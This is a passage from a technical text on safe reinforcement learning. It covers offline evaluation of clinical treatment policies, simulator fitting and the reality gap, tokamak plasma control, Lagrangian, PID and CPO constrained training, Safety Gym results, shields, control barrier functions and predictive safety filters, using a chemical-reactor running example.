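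At first the learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0069, on a reward in which the whole disability scale spans one unit. After Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But three-month disability depends heavily on how ill the patient was on admission, so Rhee predicted each patient's disability from admission data alone and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. With both parts of the reward adjusted this way, the gain fell to 0.0025, which was not statistically significant.

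The result shows that a very small p-value can depend on how the analyst defines the reward. The policy may still be useful, because the adjustment may also remove some real benefit, about a quarter by Rhee's estimate. Rhee also found that the value estimates produced during training were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

A common check, the *E-value*, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an approximate E-value of 18, which looks very secure, but the bias came from a recorded factor, stroke severity, acting through the reward.

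The OVISS study (2025), described in *ABC’S of AI*, trained a model to decide when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in septic shock. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected lower mortality if the model had guided treatment (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Under the usual approximation for common outcomes, that ratio implies an E-value of only 1.46, which means that an unmeasured factor associated with both the treatment and death by risk ratios of about 1.5 could account for the whole effect.

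Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used conservative Q-learning to choose a steroid dose each day. They trained the policy on one American database and validated it on another. Validating on a second database can reveal overfitting to one hospital, but if doctors everywhere give more of a drug to sicker patients, both databases will contain the same confounding.

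None of these three studies tested its policy prospectively. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, published in June 2026, still calls for prospective evaluation before deployment, though this does not prove that no such trial exists. The randomised VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the first drug reaches a lower or a higher dose, and compares deaths within 28 days. It may show whether starting earlier helps on average, but neither group follows a learned policy. A later section covers live trials of learning algorithms in digital health.

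### Fitting a simulator and allowing for its errors

A simulator can answer a question that logs cannot, such as what happens at 97 °C with the valve nearly closed. But its answer comes from equations, and someone has to fit their unknown parameters $\xi$, such as the rate at which the coolant removes heat. The usual approach is to choose the values that best predict recorded transitions:

$$\hat\xi=\arg\min_\xi\sum_t\left\|s_{t+1}-f_\xi(s_t,a_t)\right\|^2$$

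Small errors at each step may add up to a large error over a batch. If the simulator underestimates heating by 0.05 °C every five minutes and nothing corrects it, the error reaches about 14 °C after 24 hours. The engineer should therefore simulate whole batches that were not used to fit the simulator and compare their peak temperatures with the recorded peaks. Some of those batches should include deliberate, harmless changes to the valve, because a simulator that is accurate for the operators' usual changes may still be wrong about others.

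The remaining difference between the simulator and the real system is called the *reality gap*. Training tends to make it worse. If the simulated coolant works better than the real coolant in some unusual condition, the optimiser will steer towards that condition, just as an offline learner favours actions whose value it overestimates.

*Domain randomisation* varies the uncertain parameters between training episodes, so the policy cannot rely on one exact value. It maximises the average return over a chosen distribution. Robust training instead maximises the return under the worst plausible parameters in a set $\Xi$:

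$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\left[J(\pi,\xi)\right]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\pi\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}J(\pi,\xi)$$

Suppose the reactor's cooling is normal 90 per cent of the time, weakened by deposits 8 per cent of the time, and badly weakened 2 per cent of the time. An overheated batch yields nothing.

| Set point | Yield, normal cooling | Yield, weakened cooling | Yield, badly weakened cooling | Average |
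|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 °C | 76 | 0 | 0 | 68.4 |
| 90 °C | 74 | 74 | 0 | 72.5 |
| 85 °C | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72.0 |

Training in a simulator with only normal cooling selects 95 °C. Domain randomisation selects 90 °C, which lowers yield by two points on a normal day and still overheats 2 per cent of batches. Robust training selects 85 °C and lowers yield by four points. Because domain randomisation maximises an average, it needs a separate limit on overheating.

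Randomisation also slows training, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found in their experiments. Giving the policy recent temperatures and valve positions as inputs can avoid part of the loss in yield, because the policy can then estimate the cooling strength early in the batch and run hotter when the cooling is good.

Robust training can be excessively cautious for a technical reason. Its standard version applies the worst case separately at every step:

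$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

This makes the problem much easier to compute, but it allows the cooling to be weak in one state and strong in the next, whichever does more damage. Real deposits don't change every five minutes, so the policy gives up some performance to protect against a combination that cannot occur. It still has no protection against anything outside the set, such as a hot spot that the simulator leaves out.

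### Controlling a fusion plasma from simulation

A policy trained in simulation has controlled a real and very unstable system, the plasma in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion research. TCV has 19 control coils, and its controller must adjust their voltages thousands of times a second. Conventional control uses separate loops for the plasma's position, current and shape, which engineers have to design and tune for each new configuration.

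In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these loops with one neural network. It took 92 magnetic and current measurements as input and set all 19 voltages 10,000 times a second. They trained it with MPO, the algorithm on which DMPO builds. This policy network had to be small enough to run in real time, while the critic could be larger because it was used only in training.

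The simulator computed how the coil voltages change the magnetic field and the shape of the plasma, but it did not model in detail how heat and current move within the plasma. The team represented those processes with a few parameters, including the plasma's electrical resistance and pressure, and varied them over ranges estimated from earlier experiments. The simulator also modelled sensor noise and delays in the power supplies. The researchers ended an episode with a penalty if it reached conditions where they knew the simulator or the hardware was unreliable, so that the policy learned to avoid those conditions.

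The policy then ran on TCV without further training. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed control to the learned policy at a set time. In one demonstration, the policy tracked the plasma current with a typical error of 0.6 per cent and the boundary to within about 8 millimetres. Other policies produced elongated plasmas, a "snowflake" shape, and two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

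This is much stronger evidence of transfer than success in a simulator, but TCV had advantages that a chemical reactor with a poorly understood reaction would mostly lack. The physics of the magnetic fields is well understood, years of data were available for setting the parameter ranges, and discharges last only a couple of seconds. The demonstration also covered only selected shapes, so it doesn't establish a failure rate over hundreds of discharges.

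The transfer was also imperfect. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) list limited accuracy, persistent errors and long training times as drawbacks of the original method. They redesigned the reward and gave the policy the accumulated error as an input, similar to the integral term in a PID controller. In simulation, these changes improved shape accuracy by up to 65 per cent and cut training time for new tasks to a third or less. New experiments on TCV supported the simulated improvements. A later section covers the 2026 PACMAN fusion tests.

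### Signs of inadequate records or simulators

Some warnings appear before anyone runs the new policy. Rhee proposes a six-step checklist for clinical records that covers several of them, though it comes from a single registry and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere. For records, the main signs are these:

- Very few records carry most of the weight. In the stroke data, the effective sample was 0.21 per cent of the total, against a threshold of about 10 per cent in the checklist.
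- An obviously bad policy, such as never treating anyone or never opening the valve, scores as well as the experts.
- The estimated value exceeds what is physically possible or implies an implausible gain.
- The recommendations change when the analyst alters the random seed, the grouping of states or the evaluation method.
- The advantage shrinks sharply once the reward no longer reflects how sick the patient, or how good the raw material, was at the start.
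- People who made the original decisions can name a reason for them that the log omits.
- The log contains too few failures to estimate the risk. Even 3,650 batches without overheating are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk of 0.08 per cent per batch. That is 30 times the one in 36,500 needed to keep the annual risk below 1 per cent.

A simulator needs different checks:

- It predicts the next reading well but misses the peak temperature of a whole batch.
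- It matches past operation but not a small, deliberate change to the valve.
- The learned policy spends much of its time in conditions for which the plant has no measurements.
- A small change to an uncertain parameter, well within the range the data allow, turns a good policy into one that overheats.
- The policy's advantage depends on something odd that engineers cannot explain physically, such as rapid valve movements that seem to remove heat for free.

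Inadequate records can still suggest small changes to existing practice. Gottesman and colleagues recommend looking for such changes, for which many records remain relevant. The reactor's logs may be inadequate for a new policy covering all 288 valve decisions, but they could show that batches at 88 °C have yielded more than batches at 86 °C under the same operators and with similar raw material. The engineer could then test that difference on the plant at little risk.

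## Training a policy under constraints

A simulator lets the engineer search for a better policy without overheating real batches, but that policy still has to respect the limit. A fixed penalty for breaking the limit can miss the best policy that respects it, so training algorithms usually adjust the penalty as they go. OpenAI's release post *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

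### The Lagrangian method

Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $b$ the budget. The *Lagrangian* combines them into one objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable price on cost. Training looks for the policy that maximises $L$ when $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes $L$ smallest:

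$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ L(\pi,\lambda)$$

If a policy exceeds the budget, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit, so the policy cannot be the solution. If a policy stays within the budget, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $J(\pi)$. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the budget.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. The policy step holds $\lambda$ fixed and improves the policy for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, which any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can do. With policy gradients and a step size $\alpha$, it is

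$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\nabla_\theta J - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta J_C\big)$$

The multiplier step then moves $\lambda$ in the direction that lowers $L$. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - b)$, so a step of size $\eta$ against it gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - b)\big)$$

The penalty weight rises by $\eta$ times the amount by which harm exceeds its limit, and falls when harm is below the limit. It never drops below zero, because a negative weight would reward harm.

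### The two reactor policies

With the limit at 0.5 per cent, the choice is again between policy A (10,000 euros and a 0.1 per cent risk per batch) and policy B (12,000 euros and 2 per cent). Earnings are in thousands of euros. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 1,000, and every policy step finds the better policy for the current multiplier. B is better until the multiplier passes the break-even value of about 105. Each update under B adds $1{,}000 \times (0.02 - 0.005) = 15$ to the multiplier, and each update under A subtracts 4.

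| Updates | Policy | Change per update | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | B | +15 | 120 |
| 9–12 | A | −4 | 104 |
| 13 | B | +15 | 119 |
| 14–17 | A | −4 | 103 |
| 18 | B | +15 | 118 |
| 19–22 | A | −4 | 102 |
| 23 | B | +15 | 117 |
| 24–26 | A | −4 | 105 |
| 27 | B | +15 | 120 |

After update 27 the multiplier is back at 120, and the last 19 updates repeat for ever. Four of every 19 updates, or about 21 per cent, use B. The average risk over a cycle is exactly 0.5 per cent and the average earnings are 10.42, the same as for the best mixture. But training never produces a single policy with those properties, because it alternates between A, which leaves most of the risk budget unused, and B, which runs at four times the limit. An engineer who stops at an arbitrary moment has about a one in five chance of keeping B. It is safer to save the policies during training, test them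 on fresh simulated batches and discard any that exceed the limit.

The first eight updates add violations that later cycles do not offset. A multiplier that starts at zero equals $\eta$ times the total excess so far, provided it has not returned to zero. If each update used 100 batches, about 16 of the first 800 would overheat, 12 more than the limit allows. This does no harm in a simulator, but on the plant the 800 batches would take more than two years, and the overheating would injure people or damage the vessel.

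A larger step size ends this first phase sooner but makes the multiplier react more strongly to noise. Suppose the plant updated the multiplier after every batch, with the step size still at 1,000. The first overheated batch would raise the multiplier from 0 to 995, and each cool batch would then lower it by 5. The plant would run A for about 178 batches because of that one batch, even if a faulty valve had caused the overheating.

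### Damping the oscillation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier step is a form of integral control. It adds up past errors, like the integral term of the reactor's PID controller. Integral control tends to oscillate when it is badly tuned.

The two policies show why. Suppose training adjusts the probability $q$ of using B and changes it gradually, at a speed $\kappa$ times the slope of $L$. The multiplier follows its usual rule, written here in continuous time:

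$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \kappa\,(2 - 0.019\,\lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,(0.019\,q - 0.004)$$

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2q}{dt^2} = -0.019^2\,\kappa\,\eta\,(q - 0.21)$$

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. The share of B oscillates around 21 per cent without settling, and the Lagrange multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the risk does. In most real problems, the curvature of the reward and cost functions provides some damping, but often too little. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the robot tasks they tried.

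Their remedy is to set the multiplier with all three PID terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess $J_C - b$, and $I$ is its running sum, which the algorithm keeps at zero or above. The last term, $\partial$, is the rise in cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds $-0.019^2\,\kappa\,K_P\,dq/dt$, which acts as friction. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing towards the limit, so it can act before a violation.

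On a simulated four-legged robot, adding the proportional term removed the oscillations and kept the reward high. A large integral gain alone also removed them, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robot learned less. Stooke and colleagues also address the multiplier's sensitivity to the units of reward. If the reactor's engineer expressed earnings in euros instead of thousands of euros, the multiplier's break-even value would rise to about 105,263, and the multiplier would need 7,018 updates to pass it instead of eight. They rescale the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, which made learning nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

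Later work is less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and the ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms add settings to tune, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that gains chosen for one task rarely work well on another.

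Zhang and colleagues borrow a different controller, active disturbance rejection control. It estimates from recent costs how much the policy's own learning is pushing the cost up or down, and corrects the multiplier for that. It also replaces the fixed limit with a moving target. If the cost starts at $J_0$ and is steady, the target at time $t$ is

$$b + (J_0 - b)(1 + \omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

where $\omega$ sets how fast the limit tightens. For a reactor policy that starts at a risk of 2 per cent, the target is still 1.6 per cent when $\omega t = 1$ and reaches 0.56 per cent when $\omega t = 5$. The gradual tightening prevents abrupt price changes, but it deliberately tolerates violations early on, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

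Two other remedies change how the penalty is set. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) adds a barrier that pushes the policy away from the limit before it gets there. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. For the reactor, this could mean a large multiplier near 100 °C and a small one at 80 °C.

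### Constrained Policy Optimization

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every policy during training close to the limit, not only the last one. Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy in small steps and calculates the multiplier from scratch for each step, so it doesn't need many updates to correct an old multiplier.

Let $A(s,a)$ be the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much more reward it is expected to bring than the current policy's usual behaviour, and let $A_C(s,a)$ be the same quantity for cost. From the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO looks for the next policy by solving

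$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_C(s,a)] \le b, \qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

The first condition limits the new policy's predicted cost. The second limits the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed. The policies that satisfy this second condition form the *trust region*. The region is necessary because the predictions of reward and cost both use states that the old policy visited. A policy that runs the reactor hotter will reach temperatures that the old policy seldom reached, so the predictions get worse as the new policy moves further from the old one.

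Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far the cost can exceed the budget after an exact solution of this problem:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. CPO may therefore exceed the limit even with exact calculations, and the allowance can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_C = 0.001$, the allowance is 1.4. If the cost is the probability that a batch overheats, which cannot exceed 1, the bound is useless. A much smaller trust region would tighten the bound but make learning very slow.

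The practical algorithm weakens the guarantee further. A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so CPO uses linear approximations of reward and cost near the current policy and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. It then shortens the step until the original conditions hold, but it can check them only with estimates from sampled data.

Sampling error matters a lot when violations are rare. If the engineer ran 100 batches under B, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at most one would overheat. If the engineer saw one overheat and took B's risk to be 1 per cent, the best mixture would seem to use B in 44 per cent of batches. That mixture's true risk would be 0.94 per cent, almost twice the limit.

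After a bad step, no policy in the trust region may satisfy the approximate constraint. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g_C^{\top}H^{-1}g_C}}\;H^{-1}g_C$$

where $g_C$ is the gradient of the cost and $H$ the curvature of the KL divergence. The recovery step starts only after the estimated cost is already too high, so it repairs a violation instead of preventing one. To leave a margin for all these errors, Achiam and colleagues also add to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

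*Constrained Policy Optimization* tested its algorithm, CPO, on simulated robots that earned rewards for running in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often corrected too much or too little. In one task, the Lagrangian method seemed to comply until about update 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose sharply because the multiplier, which sets the penalty on cost, had been adequate for a robot that could barely move. Fixed penalties did worse in the same task. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

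### The Safety Gym experiments of 2019

Two years later, a larger comparison in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, reversed this ranking. The paper introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated navigation tasks. A simple point robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target, with two levels of clutter for each task. Obstacles include danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects, and the layout changes at random in every episode.

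Each step with an unsafe contact costs 1, and the limit was an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode. The point robot and car trained for 10 million steps and the four-legged robot for 100 million, with three runs per task. Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard unconstrained algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with Lagrangian versions of both. The scores below are averages over all 18 tasks, relative to unconstrained PPO:

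| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess over the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit, while CPO exceeded it on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below any that meets it, so CPO's higher return does not compensate. They attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors on harder tasks. They also left out the learned estimate of future danger and tuned all the algorithms by hand, so a better-tuned CPO might have done better.

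The Lagrangian methods met the limit, but with a large loss in performance. On the four-legged robot their returns were 0.00 and 0.05, so these policies were safe but accomplished almost nothing. A policy can also meet the limit and still have many accidents. A point robot that stayed exactly at the limit for all 10 million steps would have spent 250,000 of them in unsafe contact.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

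More recent studies compare the same families of methods, and several track violations during training. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) tested penalty, Lagrangian and trust-region methods on four locomotion and four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark suite. It reports that its own method, C3PO, stayed within the limit in most training iterations, so some still violated it. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) covers operations research problems, such as scheduling, instead of robot tasks. It tested eight algorithms, including CPO and both ordinary and PID-controlled Lagrangian methods, and recorded their average number of constraint breaches per episode throughout training.

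Zhang and colleagues also counted violations throughout training. Compared with earlier Lagrangian methods, their controller reduced the rate of violations by up to 74 per cent, their size by up to 89 per cent and the average cost by up to 67 per cent. These are best cases, so typical improvements are smaller, and none of the figures implies zero violations. In the paper on multiplier networks, every method used the same underlying algorithm, which makes it easier to attribute differences to the multiplier. The paper reports that its method outperformed the ordinary and PID-controlled versions.

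These results do not show which method is best in general. In three of the four papers, the best-performing method is the one the paper proposes, and researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. All four papers used simulated problems. An engineer could reasonably start with a Lagrangian method, because it is easy to add to an existing algorithm, and then compare it with one or two others in the reactor's simulator.

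Milosevic and colleagues use a different method, which sometimes needs no multiplier. After a violation of size $c$, it scales the current reward and all later rewards by $e^{-kc}$, as if the episode might have ended there. With $k = 0.7$ per degree, a batch that overshot by 1 °C for one reading and yielded 74 would count as about 37. Using this method, a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles achieved its most realistic gait after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for an established method. The method suits operating limits but does not in general keep the expected total cost within a budget.

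### What constrained training can promise

When constrained training succeeds, the final policy has a low expected cost under the dynamics it trained on. For the reactor, it matters that this result is limited to the final policy, its expected cost and the training dynamics.

The Lagrangian method's guarantee applies only at the end of training because the algorithm has to find the right multiplier by observing violations. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on changing the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the algorithm may go through many unsafe policies before it converges. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) concludes that the Lagrangian method may not suit problems where safety is crucial during training. Ray and colleagues add that standard model-free algorithms without stored experience must keep encountering unsafe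 events to learn about them. Any reactor training of this kind should therefore be done in the simulator.

As with any limit on an average, individual batches can still overheat, and setting the budget to zero does not prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the usual Safety Gym limit from 25 to 0, and the Lagrangian methods could no longer earn a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training. One reason may be that a zero budget never leaves any slack, so updates can raise the multiplier but never lower it. In the reactor, policy A would add 1 to the multiplier at every update, and after about 9,900 updates the algorithm would favour leaving the reactor idle.

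The promise also depends on the dynamics staying the same. If deposits on the cooling surfaces doubled both policies' risk of overheating, the mixture that met the 0.5 per cent limit in training would overheat 1 per cent of batches. A multiplier fixed after training cannot respond to this change, and one that keeps adapting on the plant responds only after batches have overheated. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) treats learning under changing dynamics as a separate problem.

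### Reading training curves for hidden violations

A cost curve usually shows the mean over many episodes, so it can end below the limit even when some episodes exceed it. The reader should therefore also look at the worst episodes. *Saute RL* reports costs during training on a simulated car task. With a Lagrangian version of TRPO, the mean cost was 16.7, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. PID control lowered the mean to 13.7, but its worst 1 per cent of episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary Lagrangian method.

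Smoothing and averaging hide oscillation. In the reactor example, a moving average over 19 updates settles at exactly 0.5 per cent, although every cycle includes four updates at 2 per cent. Averaging many runs that oscillate out of step has the same effect. Plotting each run's unsmoothed curve against the limit would show the violations. In a plot of the multiplier, a repeating sawtooth means that the policy keeps switching, and a multiplier that is still climbing at the end of training has not yet reached a value that keeps the policy within the limit.

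Summary figures for the whole of training need similar care. Ray and colleagues recommend the average cost per step, which counts every unsafe event, but acknowledge that a steady run and one that oscillates widely can have the same average. Stooke and colleagues instead sum any excess over the limit at each update. Suppose each reactor update uses 100 batches. Over a cycle of 1,900 batches, about 9.5 overheat, exactly what the limit allows, so the average cost shows no problem. The summed excess is 6 overheated batches, all from the updates under B. Reporting both figures shows how much harm occurred and whether the policies complied throughout training.

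What the curve shows about safety also depends on which policy and which cost it describes. In the 2023 trajectory-optimisation paper, the final tests removed the random variation from the robot's actions and readjusted the multiplier, and the robot made fewer safety errors than in training. Those tests are fair evidence about the finished policy but not about the risk of training it. Achiam and colleagues plotted most of their main curves using the cost with the added danger estimate, which overstates the true cost and so errs on the safe side. A discounted cost understates the true cost, because a batch that overheats in its last hour barely affects the curve.

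## Checking and correcting each action

A policy that meets its limit on average can still overheat a particular batch. The plant can guard against this by checking each valve position before the valve moves. In the usual design, the learned policy proposes an action, and a *safety filter* uses a model of the process to predict its effect. If the action passes the check, the plant carries it out unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it, usually with the closest action that passes. If the filter finds no acceptable action, a *backup policy* takes over. This is a trusted controller that can bring the system back to a safe condition. For the reactor, the backup could hold the coolant valve fully open until the temperature falls below 85 °C.

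*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) relates this design to the Simplex architecture, an older engineering scheme in which a simple, well-understood controller overrides a complex one. The filter does not need information about the policy's neural network, and its model can leave out the yield because it only has to predict the temperature.

### Shields

A *shield* blocks actions after which a formal model cannot guarantee safety. The engineer divides the system into a finite number of states, marks the unsafe ones and lists the possible transitions. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states to find how dangerous every other state is, assuming the best possible actions from there on.

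In practice, the transition probabilities come from data and are uncertain. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a range $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of plausible probabilities for each action. The risk $\beta$ is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere

$$\beta(s) = \min_a\ \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\left[\beta(s')\right]$$

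Suppose the reactor is at 97 °C and the policy proposes to leave the valve where it is. The temperature will either rise to 99 °C, where 4 per cent of batches overheat even with the best response, or fall to 95 °C, where none overheat with the best response. The chance of reaching 99 °C, estimated from the records, is 10 per cent, but anything from 5 to 15 per cent is plausible. The risk of overheating is therefore 0.4 per cent using the estimate and 0.6 per cent using the worst plausible value. If the limit for the rest of the batch is 0.5 per cent, a shield that relies on the estimate allows the action, and a robust shield, which uses the worst plausible value, blocks it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report experiments in which shields that relied on a single estimate broke their safety limit.

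The backward calculation can take a long time, but it happens before operation, and checking an action afterwards is quick. The difficulty is that the number of states grows rapidly with the number of variables. With 50 bands for each variable, three variables give 125,000 states and six give more than 15 billion.

A shield works from the start of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on a simulated grid where an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With risk thresholds of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the shielded agents had few violations and earned high rewards early. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

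Goodall and Belardinelli compared two shields, both given the exact transition probabilities. Their own, RECREG, allows an action if the risk is small enough when the backup policy takes over from the next step. Each step has its own risk allowance, and together these must not exceed the limit for the whole episode. Dividing a 0.5 per cent limit equally among the reactor's 288 decisions would allow about 0.0017 per cent each. Goodall and Belardinelli say equal division is typically too conservative, and suggest carrying unused risk forward. With the other shield, ProbShield, the learner divides the remaining risk among the possible next states, so it has many more choices to learn. In the results below, safety is the share of episodes without a violation.

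| Simulated task | Required safety | RECREG safety | ProbShield safety | RECREG return | ProbShield return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 97.8% | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.995 | 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward on every task. Each shield fell short of the required safety on one task, but by no more than the reported margin of error, so chance could explain both shortfalls. The tasks were small and had known probabilities, which is the easiest case for a shield.

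### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* limits how fast the system may approach the boundary. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the reactor, $h = 100 - T$, the margin in degrees. In the version for systems that act in steps, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, describe, every action must satisfy

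$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_k), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1$$

At 95 °C the margin is 5 °C. If the margin may shrink by at most 20 per cent per step, $\rho$ is 0.8 and the next margin must be at least 4 °C, so the next temperature may not exceed 96 °C. The filter therefore cuts a proposed rise of 3 °C to 1 °C, or to 0.5 °C if disturbances may add another 0.5 °C.

The filter then converts the permitted rise into a valve position. Ignoring the coolant's ten-minute delay for now, suppose the temperature would rise by 5 °C in five minutes with the valve closed, and each 10 percentage points of opening reduces that rise by 1 °C. The filter would raise the policy's proposed opening from 20 per cent to 40 per cent, or to 45 per cent with the allowance for disturbances.

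Without disturbances, a policy that always pushes for more heat would take the reactor from 95 °C to 96 °C, 96.8 °C and then 97.4 °C. It would be at 99.5 °C after ten steps and never reach 100 °C. With the allowance, the filter permits no planned rise at 97.5 °C and requires cooling above that. If the filter left out the allowance and each step added an unplanned 0.5 °C, the temperature would pass 100 °C after 25 minutes and settle near 102.5 °C.

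This filter needs only a prediction of how the next action changes the margin. When the action has a linear effect and there is one limit, a short formula gives the smallest correction, so the filter needs very little computation. It guarantees that the margin stays positive at every measurement, but the temperature could still cross the limit between measurements. The guarantee holds only if every safe state has an available action that satisfies the condition. Defining the margin as $100 - T$ does not prove this, because the valve may be too small to stop a fast reaction.

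### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* accepts an action only if it can still compute a safe path back afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger described a filter of this kind for nonlinear systems in a 2021 paper. It resembles model predictive control, except that it looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal $a$:

$$\min_{v_0,\dots,v_{N-1}} (v_0 - a)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, v_k), \quad T_k \le 100 - m_k, \quad x_N \in S_{\text{backup}}$$

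Here $m_k$ is a margin for errors that accumulate over $k$ steps, and $S_{\text{backup}}$ is a region where the backup policy is known to keep the reactor safe indefinitely. If the filter finds no plan at some later step, it carries out the rest of the previous plan and then switches to the backup policy.

Suppose the proposed action would raise the reactor from 95 °C to 98 °C. The model predicts that if the valve were then fully opened, the temperature would climb another 1.5 °C, to a peak of 99.5 °C, before falling. The filter therefore accepts the full 3 °C rise, whereas the barrier allowed only 1 °C. With a 1 °C margin for model errors, the filter would cut the rise to 2.5 °C.

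For high-dimensional tasks such as video games, RECREG makes a similar check with a learned model. It repeatedly simulates taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy, and allows the action if few enough runs end in a violation. The check is unreliable if the learned model is inaccurate.

The three constructions have different requirements and give different guarantees:

| | Model needed | Computing load | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
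|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A finite set of states with known or bounded transition probabilities | Heavy beforehand, light in operation | The probability of a violation stays within the limit |
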